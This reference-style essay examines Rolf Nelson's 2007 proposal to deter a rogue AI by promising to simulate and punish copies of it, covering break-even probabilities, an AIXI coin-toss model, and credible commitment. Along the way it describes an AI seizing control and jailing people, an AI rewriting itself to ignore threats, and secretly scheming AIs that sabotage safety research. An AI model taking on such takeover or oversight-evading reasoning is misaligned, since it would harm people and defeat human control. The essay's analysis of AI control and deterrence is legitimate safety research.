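# Nelson's attack: deterring a future AI by making it doubt whether it is in a simulation

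## What Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007

Rolf Nelson's attack is a proposal for restraining a dangerous future AI by giving it a reason to doubt that its surroundings are real. A rogue AI would be indifferent to humanity and would destroy it as a side effect of pursuing other goals. A friendly AI would act in human interests and keep its makers' promises. Nobody knows which kind of powerful AI will come first. Nelson proposed that people promise now that, if the friendly AI comes first, they will have it simulate the rogue AI that might have come instead. The simulated copy would choose whether to destroy a simulated humanity, and the friendly AI would reward or punish it for its choice. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it was not the copy, so it might leave humanity alone.

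Nelson proposed the idea in August 2007 in a message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. He called his subject "AI deterrence". The word "attack" came later. Alexey Turchin (2021) used "Rolf Nelson's attack" as a subsection heading in *Message to Any Future AI*, a text he wrote for AIs to read. He also reworked the scheme there to use far more copies.

### The message and its two promises

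Nelson asked readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. In the first, somebody invents a strong friendly AI in 2040 and things go well. In the second, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI that same year, and its only goal is to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places. This AI has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots. It isn't hostile to people, but it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone.

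He also stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can shift the odds between the two futures, and that the person making the promise will still be alive well after 2040. The first stipulation is surely false in the real world, but it rules out ordinary answers, such as doing more safety research. The remaining problem is what a person could do in 2007 to stop a rogue AI that will exist in 2040 and be far too powerful for anyone to fight.

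Nelson's first answer was a promise, which the promiser has to make loudly, publicly and credibly. It runs as follows.

1. If the friendly AI arrives in 2040, Nelson will wait until things have settled down, say until 2050, and then ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI from the other future. He labelled the copy RAI*.
2. The copy will get the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had, so that it has no reliable way of knowing that it is a copy.
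3. Nelson will let the copy run until it believes that it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
4. If the copy goes ahead, he will pull the plug and it will never calculate C. If it repents, rewrites its own code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he will let it finish.

The rogue AI therefore faces one choice with two possible settings.

| | It attacks humanity | It repents |
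|---|---|---|
| It is the original, in 2040 | Humanity dies; the AI calculates C with the whole Earth as its computer | Humanity lives; the AI calculates C by other means |
| It is the copy, in 2050 | Nelson pulls the plug; the AI never calculates C | The AI finishes C; real humanity was never in danger |

The people the scheme is meant to save are all in the upper row, where Nelson has no power because he is about to die with everyone else. He has power only in the lower row, where humanity has already won. The scheme works only if the AI cannot tell which row it is in and so has to make one decision for both.

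Nelson thought his second proposal was more powerful. He reasoned that both AIs will be smarter than any human, so they should do the hard thinking. His first promise named a specific action, but this one is a second-order promise to carry out whichever promise would have worked best. In 2050, Nelson will ask the friendly AI to consider every concrete promise he could have made in 2007 to win over a rogue AI of 2040. The friendly AI will pick the most effective one, P, and Nelson will act as if he had made P in 2007.

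For this to have any effect in 2040, the rogue AI has to read the second-order promise, run the same search to work out which P the friendly AI would pick, and respond to that P. Nobody in 2007 needs to know what P is. The arrangement guards against human mistakes in the first promise, of which there may be several. For instance, requiring the copy to rewrite its code and become friendly demands much more than requiring it to leave humanity alone, and a smaller demand might have worked better. The drawback is that the rogue AI must now predict another AI's answer to a hypothetical question, which adds to its uncertainty. Nelson also saw a danger that the friendly AI would quietly refuse to cooperate, and he could only commit to making that as unlikely as he could.

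### The ideas behind it

To deter someone is to keep them from an act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear deterrence with a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because each could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked. A second strike requires something that survives the first, but nothing would survive an attack by Nelson's rogue AI. Nelson instead proposes retaliation from a history in which the attack never happened, and this retaliation can reach only a copy of the AI.

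Precommitment is therefore important. It means binding oneself now to a later action that one may then have no reason to take. Nuclear retaliation has this difficulty, because once the missiles are in the air, striking back saves nobody. Nelson's promise is a purer case, because by 2050 the friendly AI is in charge and the danger has passed, so re-creating a rogue AI that never existed uses up resources and protects no one. In December 2007, Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) listed the ways in which an AI might be beyond deterrence. Michael Vassar replied in the comments that people might be incapable of the precommitment.

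The idea that an intelligent being might have good reason to suspect it lives in a simulation comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Nick Bostrom*, he distinguishes the simulation hypothesis, that we are living in a computer simulation, from the simulation argument, which concludes only that one of three propositions is true. Roughly, either almost no civilisation like ours survives long enough to run detailed simulations of its ancestors, or almost none that could run them choose to, or simulated people are so numerous that we are almost certainly among them.

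Bostrom's argument leaves open who the simulators are and what they want, a serious gap for anyone hoping to influence an AI's behaviour with it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares belief in a simulation to belief in an off-switch that the AI cannot block. The risk that the simulators will turn it off gives the AI an incentive to cooperate with what it takes their goals to be. But the AI needs some idea of those goals, and Nelson's promise supplies one, along with the exact test and penalty. A recent related proposal, *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), instead keeps the rule hidden. An AI that accepts its "Simulation Theology" cannot know how much harm the simulators will tolerate before they step in, so it can never judge a given harm to be safe.

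Self-locating uncertainty is doubt about which of several indistinguishable observers one is. Some writers call it indexical uncertainty, after words like "I" and "here". *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that an AI could have a fairly complete picture of the world, know that somebody is simulating agents like itself, and still not know whether it is one of them.

In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that Elga, a philosopher, had described a similar use of doubt in 2004, but with a human target. Elga's villain, Dr. Evil, learns that his opponents have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should be deterred, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not give in, but admitted that nobody could ever check.

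Unlike Dr. Evil and his duplicate, Nelson's original AI and its copy never both exist. The original exists only if the rogue AI came first, and the copy only if the friendly AI did, so an AI that doubts whether it is the original also doubts which AI came first in 2040. This is clearest in Nelson's *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), which he posted two months after the message and which recasts the scheme as a coin toss between two builders.

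How the AI responds to its doubt depends on how it makes decisions. An AI that reasons causally weighs what its action would cause in each situation it might be in. It may spare humanity because, if it is the copy, it would lose C by attacking. Once it becomes certain that it is the original, the promise gives it no reason to spare humanity, since nothing it does in 2040 can affect a simulation in another history.

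An agent that reasons evidentially asks what it should expect to be true, given that it chooses a certain act, so its choices can be evidence about where it is. Nelson saw that this might let the AI escape the deterrent. In *Things that could go wrong*, he included the possibility that such an AI would create many simulated copies of itself. If it is the kind of AI that does this, it has reason to think it is probably one of those copies rather than one of Nelson's.

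An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. It may spare humanity even when it knows that it is the original, if that policy does well enough across both histories, much as someone might pay a fair bet after losing the coin toss. The scheme therefore doesn't need to make such an agent doubt whether it is in a simulation, and the later, cooperative version relies on this.

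### Two doubts, only one of them useful

The rogue AI might have two doubts that are easy to confuse. It might doubt that Nelson, or the friendly AI acting for him, would carry out the promise in 2050. Or it might be unsure whether it is in the real world in 2040 or in a simulation in 2050 that Nelson can shut down. Turchin's summary of the scheme moves directly from the promise to the AI's uncertainty about whether it is real. But the weak point he then gives concerns only whether the promise will be carried out. He says the AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI in 2050, that the friendly AI will be able to model it, or that there will be a friendly AI at all.

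Nelson's scheme is meant to make the AI doubt whether it is in the real world, but doubt about whether the promise will be kept weakens it. Nuclear deterrence involves only doubt about the promise. Soviet leaders could wonder whether the Americans would strike back, but they did not have to wonder whether they were in a simulation.

The second doubt also depends on the first. If the AI is sure that nobody would ever keep the promise, it can be sure that Nelson's copy does not exist, and so that it is not the copy. More generally, the probability it gives to being Nelson's copy cannot exceed the probability it gives to someone having kept the promise. The first doubt does not depend on the second, because an AI might be entirely convinced that Nelson meant what he wrote and still discover, by testing its surroundings, that it is the original.

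### What has to go right

In the message, Nelson called the chance of success "low (but non-zero!)". He said that the rogue AI might be deterred, and that this probably depended on the philosophical beliefs about probability implicit in its reasoning. By December he was calling the scheme a possible "last line of defense". He thought people would have to be pretty lucky to pull it off, but that the chance was not negligible and the stakes might justify the attempt.

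His caution makes sense, because the scheme works only if five conditions all hold. If, for illustration, each had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the scheme would work about one time in thirty-two.

1. **The AI reads the promise, and in time.** Turchin expects that any AI bent on improving itself will read what people have written about AI before it reads anything else. The timing is less certain. The first item on Nelson's own list of failures was an AI that destroys the world before it gets around to considering that it might be in a simulation. He later added that even this could be a partial win, if the AI afterwards changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in.
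2. **It believes the promise.** Full confidence is unnecessary, but it must give some real weight to the possibility that a friendly AI will exist, will be able to re-create it, and will go through with the simulation.
3. **It doubts its own location.** Nothing that it can observe, and no assumption that its makers built into it, may settle that it is the original.
4. **It has something to lose in the simulation.** The copy must want a thing that the friendly AI can grant or withhold. Nelson's example is a convenient one here, because a digit of C that the AI works out inside a simulation is still the correct digit. Many other goals would not fit so neatly.
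5. **It has not made itself immune.** An AI that foresaw threats of this kind might rewrite itself to disregard them before it ever came across Nelson's message.

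## The calculation the AI is meant to make

Suppose that the rogue AI has read the promise, believes it, and cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulated copy. It still has to choose, and Nelson expected it to choose by expected value. For each action, the AI takes what it would get in each situation it might be in, multiplies that by the probability of the situation, and adds up the results. The comparison needs three quantities:

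- s, the probability the AI gives to being the simulated copy
- D, what it gets by its own goals if it destroys humanity and nobody punishes it
- G, what it gets by its own goals if it spares humanity

### The break-even probability

If the AI destroys humanity, it gets D if it is the original and nothing if it is the copy, because the friendly AI shuts the copy down. The expected value of attacking is therefore (1 − s)D. If it spares humanity, it gets G in either case. Sparing humanity is the better choice when G is greater than (1 − s)D, which rearranges to:

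s > 1 − G/D

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When D is 1, this equals the fraction of its goal that the AI gives up by sparing humanity. Nelson used D = 1 and G = 0.999, so his AI gives up a thousandth of its goal and the break-even probability is 0.1%. An AI that was 99% sure of being the original would expect 0.99 from attacking and 0.999 from holding back, so it would hold back.

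A participant in a later online debate about the scheme reached the same inequality with different letters. Pb is the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it converts the Earth into computing hardware, Pg is its chance if it leaves the Earth alone, and Pn is the probability that nobody is simulating it. The AI does better by ignoring the threat if Pb × Pn is greater than Pg. An AI that wants only to finish a calculation values each option by the chance of finishing, so Pb is D and Pg is G, while Pn is 1 − s. The participant wanted to know whether the AI would gain by rewriting itself to disregard threats. The inequality is the same in that case because the rewritten AI would attack whether it was the original or the copy.

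The formula's result depends heavily on the size of the demand. The values in the table below are illustrations, except for 0.999, which is Nelson's.

| What the AI gets if it spares humanity (G, with D = 1) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.999999 | 0.0001% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

An AI that had to give up half of what it wanted would attack unless it thought it was more likely than not to be the simulated copy. If it had to give up only a millionth, believing it had a one-in-a-million chance of being the copy would be about enough to deter it. The forum post *Alignment by default the simulation hypothesis* likewise argues that if a superintelligence would give up only a minute amount by sparing humanity, a similarly low prior probability of being in a simulation is enough for it to do so. This is a reason to ask for little, and Nelson asks for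 much less in his October draft than he did in his original message.

The formula also assumes that an AI that spares humanity gets the same amount whether it is the original or a copy. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, drops that assumption. In his version, the AI leaves humanity the Earth, and a copy that does so receives ten planets in the real universe. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values every planet equally loses one planet by sparing humanity if it is the original and gains ten if it is a copy. It should comply when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above one in eleven (about 9%).

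That is a far higher threshold than the tiny demand would suggest. If the AI could otherwise take a billion planets, Nelson's formula would put the threshold at one in a billion, but only because his copy receives its full reward. Providing that reward takes few resources when the AI wants digits of a number, but a ruinous amount when it wants planets. Matolcsi also agrees with Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who has argued against such schemes, that nobody can get an AI to give up half the universe by offering its copies less than half. In the terms used here, the original would then lose more than the copy would gain, so the AI would comply only if s were above 50%.

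The calculation also assumes that the AI cares as much about what happens in a simulation as about what happens outside one. An AI that gave simulated results less weight would need a higher s to be deterred. Finally, the calculation assumes that s is the same whichever action the AI chooses, which is false if attacking would give the AI evidence about whether it is in a simulation.

### Alice, Bob and the coin

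Nelson worked through a case in *AIXI, draft 0.21*, where the rogue AI is a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes how AIXI works. In each cycle, AIXI produces an output, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every program that could have produced its inputs so far. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the output that leads to the highest expected total reward.

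No computer could run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, limits the programs to a length l and a computing time t per cycle, but it still needs time on the order of t × 2^l. With a length limit of 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t. Nelson used AIXItl and restricted the reward in each cycle to 0 or 1.

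He then set a puzzle. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice is a super-genius who would succeed, and Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody can tell the two people or their AIs apart until it is too late. A coin toss decides who builds, so humanity seems to have a 50% chance. Nelson asks how people could improve on that.

If Bob wins, people can leave AIXI running for a long time without looking at its output, while it reads a copy of everything they know. Once they look, it effectively controls them. Nelson compares two things AIXI might do next.

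In the "UnFriendly" outcome, AIXI tricks people into building a self-maintaining army of robots to hold down its reward button permanently. It then jails or kills everyone so that nobody can dismantle the robots. Nelson assigns this outcome a value of 1 if AIXI is the only powerful AI.

In the "Grudgingly Friendly" outcome, AIXI still seizes control and builds the robots, but it leaves people reasonably free to live as they like wherever this poses no substantial risk to it. Nelson sets the value of this outcome at 0.999. He doesn't derive the number, but it makes some sense for this agent, because AIXI cannot get more than one unit of reward per cycle, and leaving people free lowers its expected reward only through the risk that they will one day interfere with the button. If AIXI put that risk at 5%, its break-even probability would also be 5%.

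Nelson's solution is for Alice to promise before the toss that, if she wins, her friendly AI will re-create the AIXI that Bob would have built and shut the copy off unless it brings about the Grudgingly Friendly outcome in its simulated world. The friendly AI will also cut off all reward if it cannot work out how the simulated world should respond to the copy's actions, so the copy cannot escape the test by acting in ways that are hard to simulate.

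AIXI now comes into existence with the same inputs whether Alice or Bob wins. The UnFriendly plan is worth 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice did, while the Grudgingly Friendly plan is worth 0.999 in both cases. If AIXI gives Alice's victory a probability above 0.1%, it will choose the Grudgingly Friendly plan and leave people their freedom. Humanity then gets some kind of friendly outcome whoever wins.

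### Ten bits of doubt

For most imaginable AIs, nobody knows how to work out s. AIXI is useful because its probabilities follow from the lengths of programs, so working out s means finding how much longer the program for "Alice won and I am the copy" is than the program for "Bob won and I am the original".

Each program has to contain the laws of nature, the history of the world and instructions for finding AIXI's inputs and outputs in that world. The histories are identical up to the coin toss, and specifying heads takes as much information as specifying tails. The programs differ mainly in how they locate AIXI. In Nelson's example, one might look for the first powerful AI and the other for the second.

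If the program for Alice's victory is k bits longer, the odds that Alice won are 1 to 2^k, so s = 1/(1 + 2^k). The table shows what AIXI would do for illustrative values of k, given that sparing humanity is always worth 0.999.

| Extra bits (k) | s | Expected value of attacking | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | Spares humanity |
| 5 | about 3% | 0.970 | Spares humanity |
| 9 | about 0.2% | 0.998 | Spares humanity |
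| 10 | just under 0.1% | 0.99902 | Attacks, by a hair |
| 12 | about 0.02% | 0.9998 | Attacks |

Nelson gives the limit as about 10 bits, which comes from the break-even probability of 0.1%, or roughly one in 2^10. He calls the quantity behind the limit the "Utility Differential", with a note to himself to explain the term. Each time what the AI gives up by sparing humanity falls to a tenth, the simulation hypothesis can be about 3.3 bits longer and still deter it.

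The simulation hypothesis could be nearly as short as its rival, even though Alice's world contains a friendly AI, its civilisation and an entire simulated world. The length of a program measures the instructions needed to specify a world, and a short program can produce a great deal of activity. Once the laws of nature and the result of the toss are specified, the friendly AI and its simulation follow without further instructions.

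However, Nelson never calculates k. The difference between "first" and "second" sounds like a matter of a few bits, but the actual instructions would have to pick out a particular machine's input channel from a description of physics, and nobody has written such a program for either case. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language could easily shift the comparison by more than ten bits in either direction. Nelson's argument therefore shows only that AIXI could be deterrable.

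Nelson did see a use for an AI that underestimates the chance that it is in a simulation. In another answer to the puzzle, people test both AIs in simulated worlds before trusting either, perhaps with the help of a third AI built only to run simulations. An AIXI that never suspected a simulation would misbehave there and be caught. An AIXI that took the possibility seriously might pass the test, but it would also be susceptible to Alice's threat. Nelson thought that the test and the threat might both work in some cases and both fail in others.

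### The transparency condition

Unlike Nelson's original message, Alice's announcement requires her friendly AI to be "transparent" to AIXI, so that AIXI can keep predicting everything that Alice and the friendly AI will do. Nelson warned that this might be hard for Alice but called it essential.

As Nelson understood AIXI, it treats any scenario it cannot compute as one in which it never gets reward again. Suppose the friendly AI plans to build a successor too complex for AIXI to compute. AIXI then expects zero reward if Alice won, whatever it does. Attacking is still worth 1 − s, but sparing humanity is now worth only 0.999(1 − s), because the copy's good behaviour no longer earns anything. Attacking is therefore worth more for every value of s below 1. Even if AIXI were 99% sure that it was the copy, it would act as if Bob had won, because only in that case does its choice affect its reward.

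Alice's friendly AI therefore has to stay within the same limits on time and program length as the agent it is trying to deter. This rules out much of what people might want from a friendly AI, including unlimited self-improvement.

Nelson noticed that the condition depends on an arbitrary feature of the design. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, zero would be the best possible reward, and AIXI would seek out scenarios it could not compute. He concluded that the transparency requirement does not apply to every rogue AI that weighs hypotheses this way.

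Later work on AIXI supports him. Ordinary probabilities for what happens next add up to one, but AIXI's can add up to less, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more inputs and take no more actions. They prove that the agent values death exactly as it would value a permanent state with zero reward. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. Such an agent would prefer to be shut off, so Nelson's penalty would not deter it. To deter it, the friendly AI would have to keep it running on low rewards.

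Martin and colleagues also prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will go on surviving, however dangerous its environment is, because it never observes its own death. This could weaken any threat of shutdown if the confidence extended to every action, but it covers only the actions AIXI actually takes. An AIXI that has always kept away from a cliff can still believe that jumping would kill it. Likewise, if AIXI has never attacked humanity, its survival so far is no evidence of what the friendly AI would do after an attack.

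It is less settled whether AIXI should treat a silent program as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of dying. They suggest that it could equally stand for total ignorance about what comes next, and examine an agent that responds to such ignorance by assuming the worst. This changes nothing for Nelson's agent, because the worst that can follow is an endless run of zeros. But Nelson's reversal depends on treating silence as death, because with rewards from −1 to 0 the worst is an endless run of −1s, and an agent that assumed this would no longer have a reason to seek out what it cannot compute.

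His transparency condition holds up better. An agent that assumes the worst about Alice's world still expects the same result there whatever it does. Wyeth and Hutter also mention that an agent could ignore programs that make no prediction and scale up the weights of the rest. Such an agent would leave Alice's world out of its calculation and attack. In both cases, a friendly AI cannot deter AIXI if AIXI cannot predict it.

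### What the draft takes for granted

Nelson introduced the draft as "the beginning of one attempt" to analyse one kind of AI, and said it used many unrealistic assumptions to simplify the problem. Earlier that month he had written another draft, about an AIXI that makes copies of itself. He later marked that earlier draft as out of date because he understood AIXI better and saw that such agents don't really work that way.

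Even in the later draft, Nelson simplifies the agent by reasoning as if it worked out the average over possible worlds, weighted by length, itself. Hutter's time-limited version runs every program for choosing actions up to the length limit and follows whichever has the best rating. These ratings approximate the ideal average.

Nelson also makes AIXI indestructible, through what he calls "some odd laws of physics". This probably helps because AIXI's model of the world does not include AIXI itself, which would make it hard for AIXI to reason about damage to its own hardware. A real AI would not be indestructible, but Nelson thought that the real world otherwise resembled the world of his puzzle, since a powerful AI that gathered enough data could work out that it was part of a larger world with regular laws.

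The friendly AI's re-creation must be perfect too, because AIXI could use any difference it detected to work out who had won the toss. The friendly AI has to work out what Bob would have built, what his AIXI would have seen, and how a world that never existed would have responded to it. Nelson wondered whether something much simpler might be enough, such as a cardboard box with the right inputs, and left the question for future work.

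The coin's fairness matters because it gives the friendly AI an even chance of coming first. The simulation hypothesis is then penalized only for its extra length. If Alice had just one chance in a hundred of winning, the odds against her would use up between six and seven of the ten bits, leaving little more than three for everything else.

Finally, the draft assumes that its AIXI can predict what a person will do better than another person can, and that the friendly AI is simple enough for AIXI to predict too. This removes most of the difficulty of making a credible promise, because AIXI will know whether Alice means what she announces or is bluffing.

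## Making a promise the AI has reason to believe

The calculation matters to the rogue AI only if it thinks somebody would keep the promise. Some threats are easy to believe because they describe what a person would do anyway, such as a shopkeeper's warning that he will match a rival's price cuts. Others describe something the person would rather not do, such as ramming a car that won't give way. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out that somebody who makes the second kind of threat has nothing to gain by carrying it out. But he can gain by binding himself in advance, because the threat may work if the other side believes he has no way out.

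Nelson's promise resembles the threat to ram the car, with an added disadvantage. A driver whose threat works never has to crash, but Nelson has to run the simulation whether or not his promise works. The promise works in the history where the rogue AI came first, while he has to run the simulation in the history where the friendly AI did. If the copy spares humanity, he doesn't have to shut it down, but he then has to let it finish its calculation.

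The AI also has to believe in both the penalty and the reward. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who defies one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit an opponent who complies. Nelson's message contains both. The AI has a reason to hold back because the friendly AI would treat a copy that spared humanity better than one that attacked.

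Suppose the AI thinks a copy has a 90% chance of finishing C if it spares humanity and a 10% chance if it attacks. With Nelson's figures, the break-even probability rises only from 0.1% to about 0.125%. If the chances are 55% and 50%, it rises to about 2%. If the AI expects the friendly AI to shut down every copy after the test to save resources, a copy gains nothing by sparing humanity, so the AI should attack.

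### Worth making but not worth keeping

Whether the promise is worth making depends on five quantities:

- q, the chance that a rogue AI comes first
- d, the chance that the promise deters it
- H, the value of human survival in that case
- p, the chance that a friendly AI comes first
- c, the cost of the simulations, including any reward

Beforehand, the promise is worth making if:

q × d × H > p × c

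Suppose q is 60% and p is 30%, with a 10% chance that neither AI arrives. Suppose also that the promise has one chance in a thousand of working, and that the loss from running the simulations is a millionth of H. Counting H as 1, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.000001 = 0.0000003. The benefit is 2,000 times the loss. The promise would be worth making as long as running the simulations lost less than 0.2% of H. In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson weighed only the small chance of success against the stakes and left out this loss, which does no harm with numbers like these.

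H is smaller than it might seem, because humanity would be surviving at the mercy of a rogue AI. Asking the AI for less is more likely to work, which raises d, but it may leave people with less, which lowers H.

Now suppose that it is 2050 and the friendly AI came first. The promiser knows that there was no rogue AI to deter, so q is zero and only c remains. Keeping the promise gives up a millionth of H and protects nobody in that world, so somebody who decides afresh in 2050 will break it. A rogue AI in 2040 can work this out, so it expects no simulation, d falls to zero, and the promise has no value in 2007 either.

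Nelson would gain most if the AI believed his promise and he never kept it, but a rogue AI that is far smarter than he is and has read everything he ever published would be hard to bluff. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false. His example is a buyer who wants to convince a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer can make this true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more. Nelson needs a similar way to commit himself to keeping his promise.

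### What could hold the promiser to his word

Schelling also saw that the bet could fail if the seller found the third party and paid him to release the buyer. Nelson is in a weaker position, because in 2050 everyone who could release him would save resources by doing so. The people his promise was meant to protect can't object, because they live in a history that didn't happen.

An honest person's promise might be enough to convince a rogue AI. Some people keep promises because they made them, and an AI that had studied such a person might expect him to keep this one. But he would probably not control the necessary computers in 2050, and he might have worded his promise so that he could drop the simulations without breaking it. A participant in a later online discussion pledged to attempt both of Nelson's proposals if a friendly AI arrived, but with changes to suit the participant's "extrapolated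 values", roughly the values one would hold after thinking things through. Under those terms, the participant might decide in 2050 that the simulations were a waste and not run them.

Reputation can also bind people to their promises. The promise must be public, as Nelson's is, and reputation works best on someone who will need others to believe his threats later. Once a friendly AI is securely in charge, there may be no more rogue AIs to threaten. People would still need to trust one another, but they might not think less of someone for declining to re-create a dangerous machine.

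A stronger method is to hand the decision to somebody else. Schelling suggests an agent whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who is not otherwise harmed by doing so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions that AI agents might serve as commitment devices. In Nelson's coin puzzle, Alice announces that she will build the duty to simulate into her friendly AI, so she has no decision left to make once she has won. However, her AI also acts on human interests. If people can correct it, they can tell it to skip the simulations, which would benefit them all. To make the promise binding, Alice would have to make her AI ignore human wishes on this point, and builders may be reluctant to do that for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

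Nelson had described a similar difficulty in *AIXI Part 3, draft 0.1*, which he later marked as out of date. An AI that can earn only limited reward considers building a simulated copy of itself that can earn more. At first it doesn't know which of the two it is, so the plan looks attractive. Halfway through, the original would discover that it is not the copy and would lose interest. It foresees this and never begins. Nelson called this the follow-through problem. He suggested handing control to a new AI that would insist on finishing the project, which is much the same as Alice's remedy, or putting the copy in a self-sufficient pod somewhere hard to reach. He also suggested letting the copy run ahead of the original, but people can't do this because they can't run the simulation until they have the friendly AI.

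In 2050, an updateless friendly AI would still compare q × d × H with p × c as if nobody yet knew which AI would come first, and would run the simulations. It might also hope for something in return from rogue AIs in other histories. No human would have to keep a promise, and perhaps nobody would have to make one, since the rogue AI would only need to predict what such a friendly AI would do.

The difficulty is deciding what "before" means. Judged from 2007, q might be 60%, but an AI that starts out knowing it came first would set q at zero and do nothing. The builders would have to choose the earlier starting point, and the rogue AI would have to believe they would have chosen it.

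*AIXI, draft 0.21* contains a brief idea along these lines. Nelson wondered whether Alice could replace her detailed instructions to her AI with the single goal of using "superrationality" to maximize its own prior probability of existing. Superrational agents choose on the assumption that others who reason as they do will choose the same way. Taken literally, this goal seems slightly wrong, because the coin toss decides whether Alice's AI exists, and deterring Bob's AIXI doesn't change the result. A better goal would be to do well for people across both results of the toss.

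Even an AI that honours its promises might make too many. *Believable Promises* imagines a group of AIs that tries to win over a rogue AI that wants paperclips by promising to devote resources to making them. The rogue AI has to wonder how much of what it was promised it will still get after the group bargains with other rogue AIs. Nelson's original reward mostly avoids this problem, because a finished calculation of C doesn't shrink when somebody else receives one, whereas a share of the planets would.

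### Promises to AIs that already exist

Since 2025, several writers have asked how people could make credible promises to AI systems for the more ordinary purpose of making deals with them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a debate held mostly at conference dinners and in online comment threads. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with an AI that secretly has its own goals but is too weak to seize power. People would put money into a foundation that serves the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research.

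Redwood Research calls credible commitment the fundamental bottleneck for such deals. A higher offer can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly high one may create more. A record of kept promises, including small immediate payments, would help, as would costly steps such as setting up an endowment. These methods suit an AI that can collect its payment and whose successors people will want to bargain with. The AI in Nelson's proposal meets neither condition. It also already has the power to destroy humanity, and Redwood Research expects powerful AIs that always want more to ignore such offers and try to take over.

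*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a legal arrangement that grew out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. An AI can't sign a contract, so the company signs contracts with several people the AI trusts. If the AI behaves well, the company must pay those people, who have promised to spend the money as the AI asks. They can sue if the company refuses. Nelson could likewise appoint trustees with the right to take him to court in 2050. Appointing many would help, because anyone who wanted to cancel the simulations would have to win over all of them. The proposal's writer nevertheless came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, which makes honesty central again.

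Developers also routinely lie to AIs to test them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that an AI accustomed to invented situations could reasonably distrust every offer. It proposes that developers never deceive AIs about deals, reserve a special string of text for honest statements, and compensate AIs that are harmed as a result of helping people. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company, including logs and quarterly public reports. Forethought hopes early adoption will leave a public trail of discussion that later AIs can recognize as genuine. Nelson's message has left a similar trail since 2007, though the trail is better evidence that he made the promise than that he would keep it.

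His scheme also conflicts with this work, because it relies on the AI suspecting that somebody else controls everything it sees. An AI that suspects this has to consider that the simulators may have made up the promise too. The threat of a penalty may still deter it, since an AI that thinks somebody is testing it has some reason to behave whoever the tester is. The doubt weakens the promised reward more, because the AI has little evidence beyond the text that a well-behaved copy will get to finish C.

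Better methods of commitment would also help people with bad intentions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can also enable extortion. One commenter on the legal proposal feared that research on commitment would make blackmail threats more credible and leave humanity worse off. If a friendly AI could commit itself to punishing simulated copies, a hostile one could do the same to get what it wanted.

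### Whether the second-order promise helps

Nelson's second proposal is to let the friendly AI choose what he promises. This would probably lead to a better promise, but it does much less to make him keep it. Someone who would abandon an explicit promise in 2050 could just as easily abandon a promise to look for a better one.

The second promise also makes cheating harder to spot. Schelling noted that a commitment loses value if its audience can't tell exactly what would count as keeping it. Anyone in 2050 can check the first promise by looking at whether the friendly AI built the copy and how it treated the copy. With the second, the friendly AI might announce that the most effective promise was a harmless one that required few resources, and no human could prove it wrong. The rogue AI could be a better judge, but only if it can reproduce the friendly AI's search.

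However, Schelling thought that negotiators could hold more firmly to a principle than to an arbitrary figure. For example, a union can defend a wage of $2.07½ an hour more convincingly if the figure comes from a rule about the cost of living. "Do whatever would have worked best" is such a principle, and it leaves no room for the excuse that Nelson worded his first promise badly.

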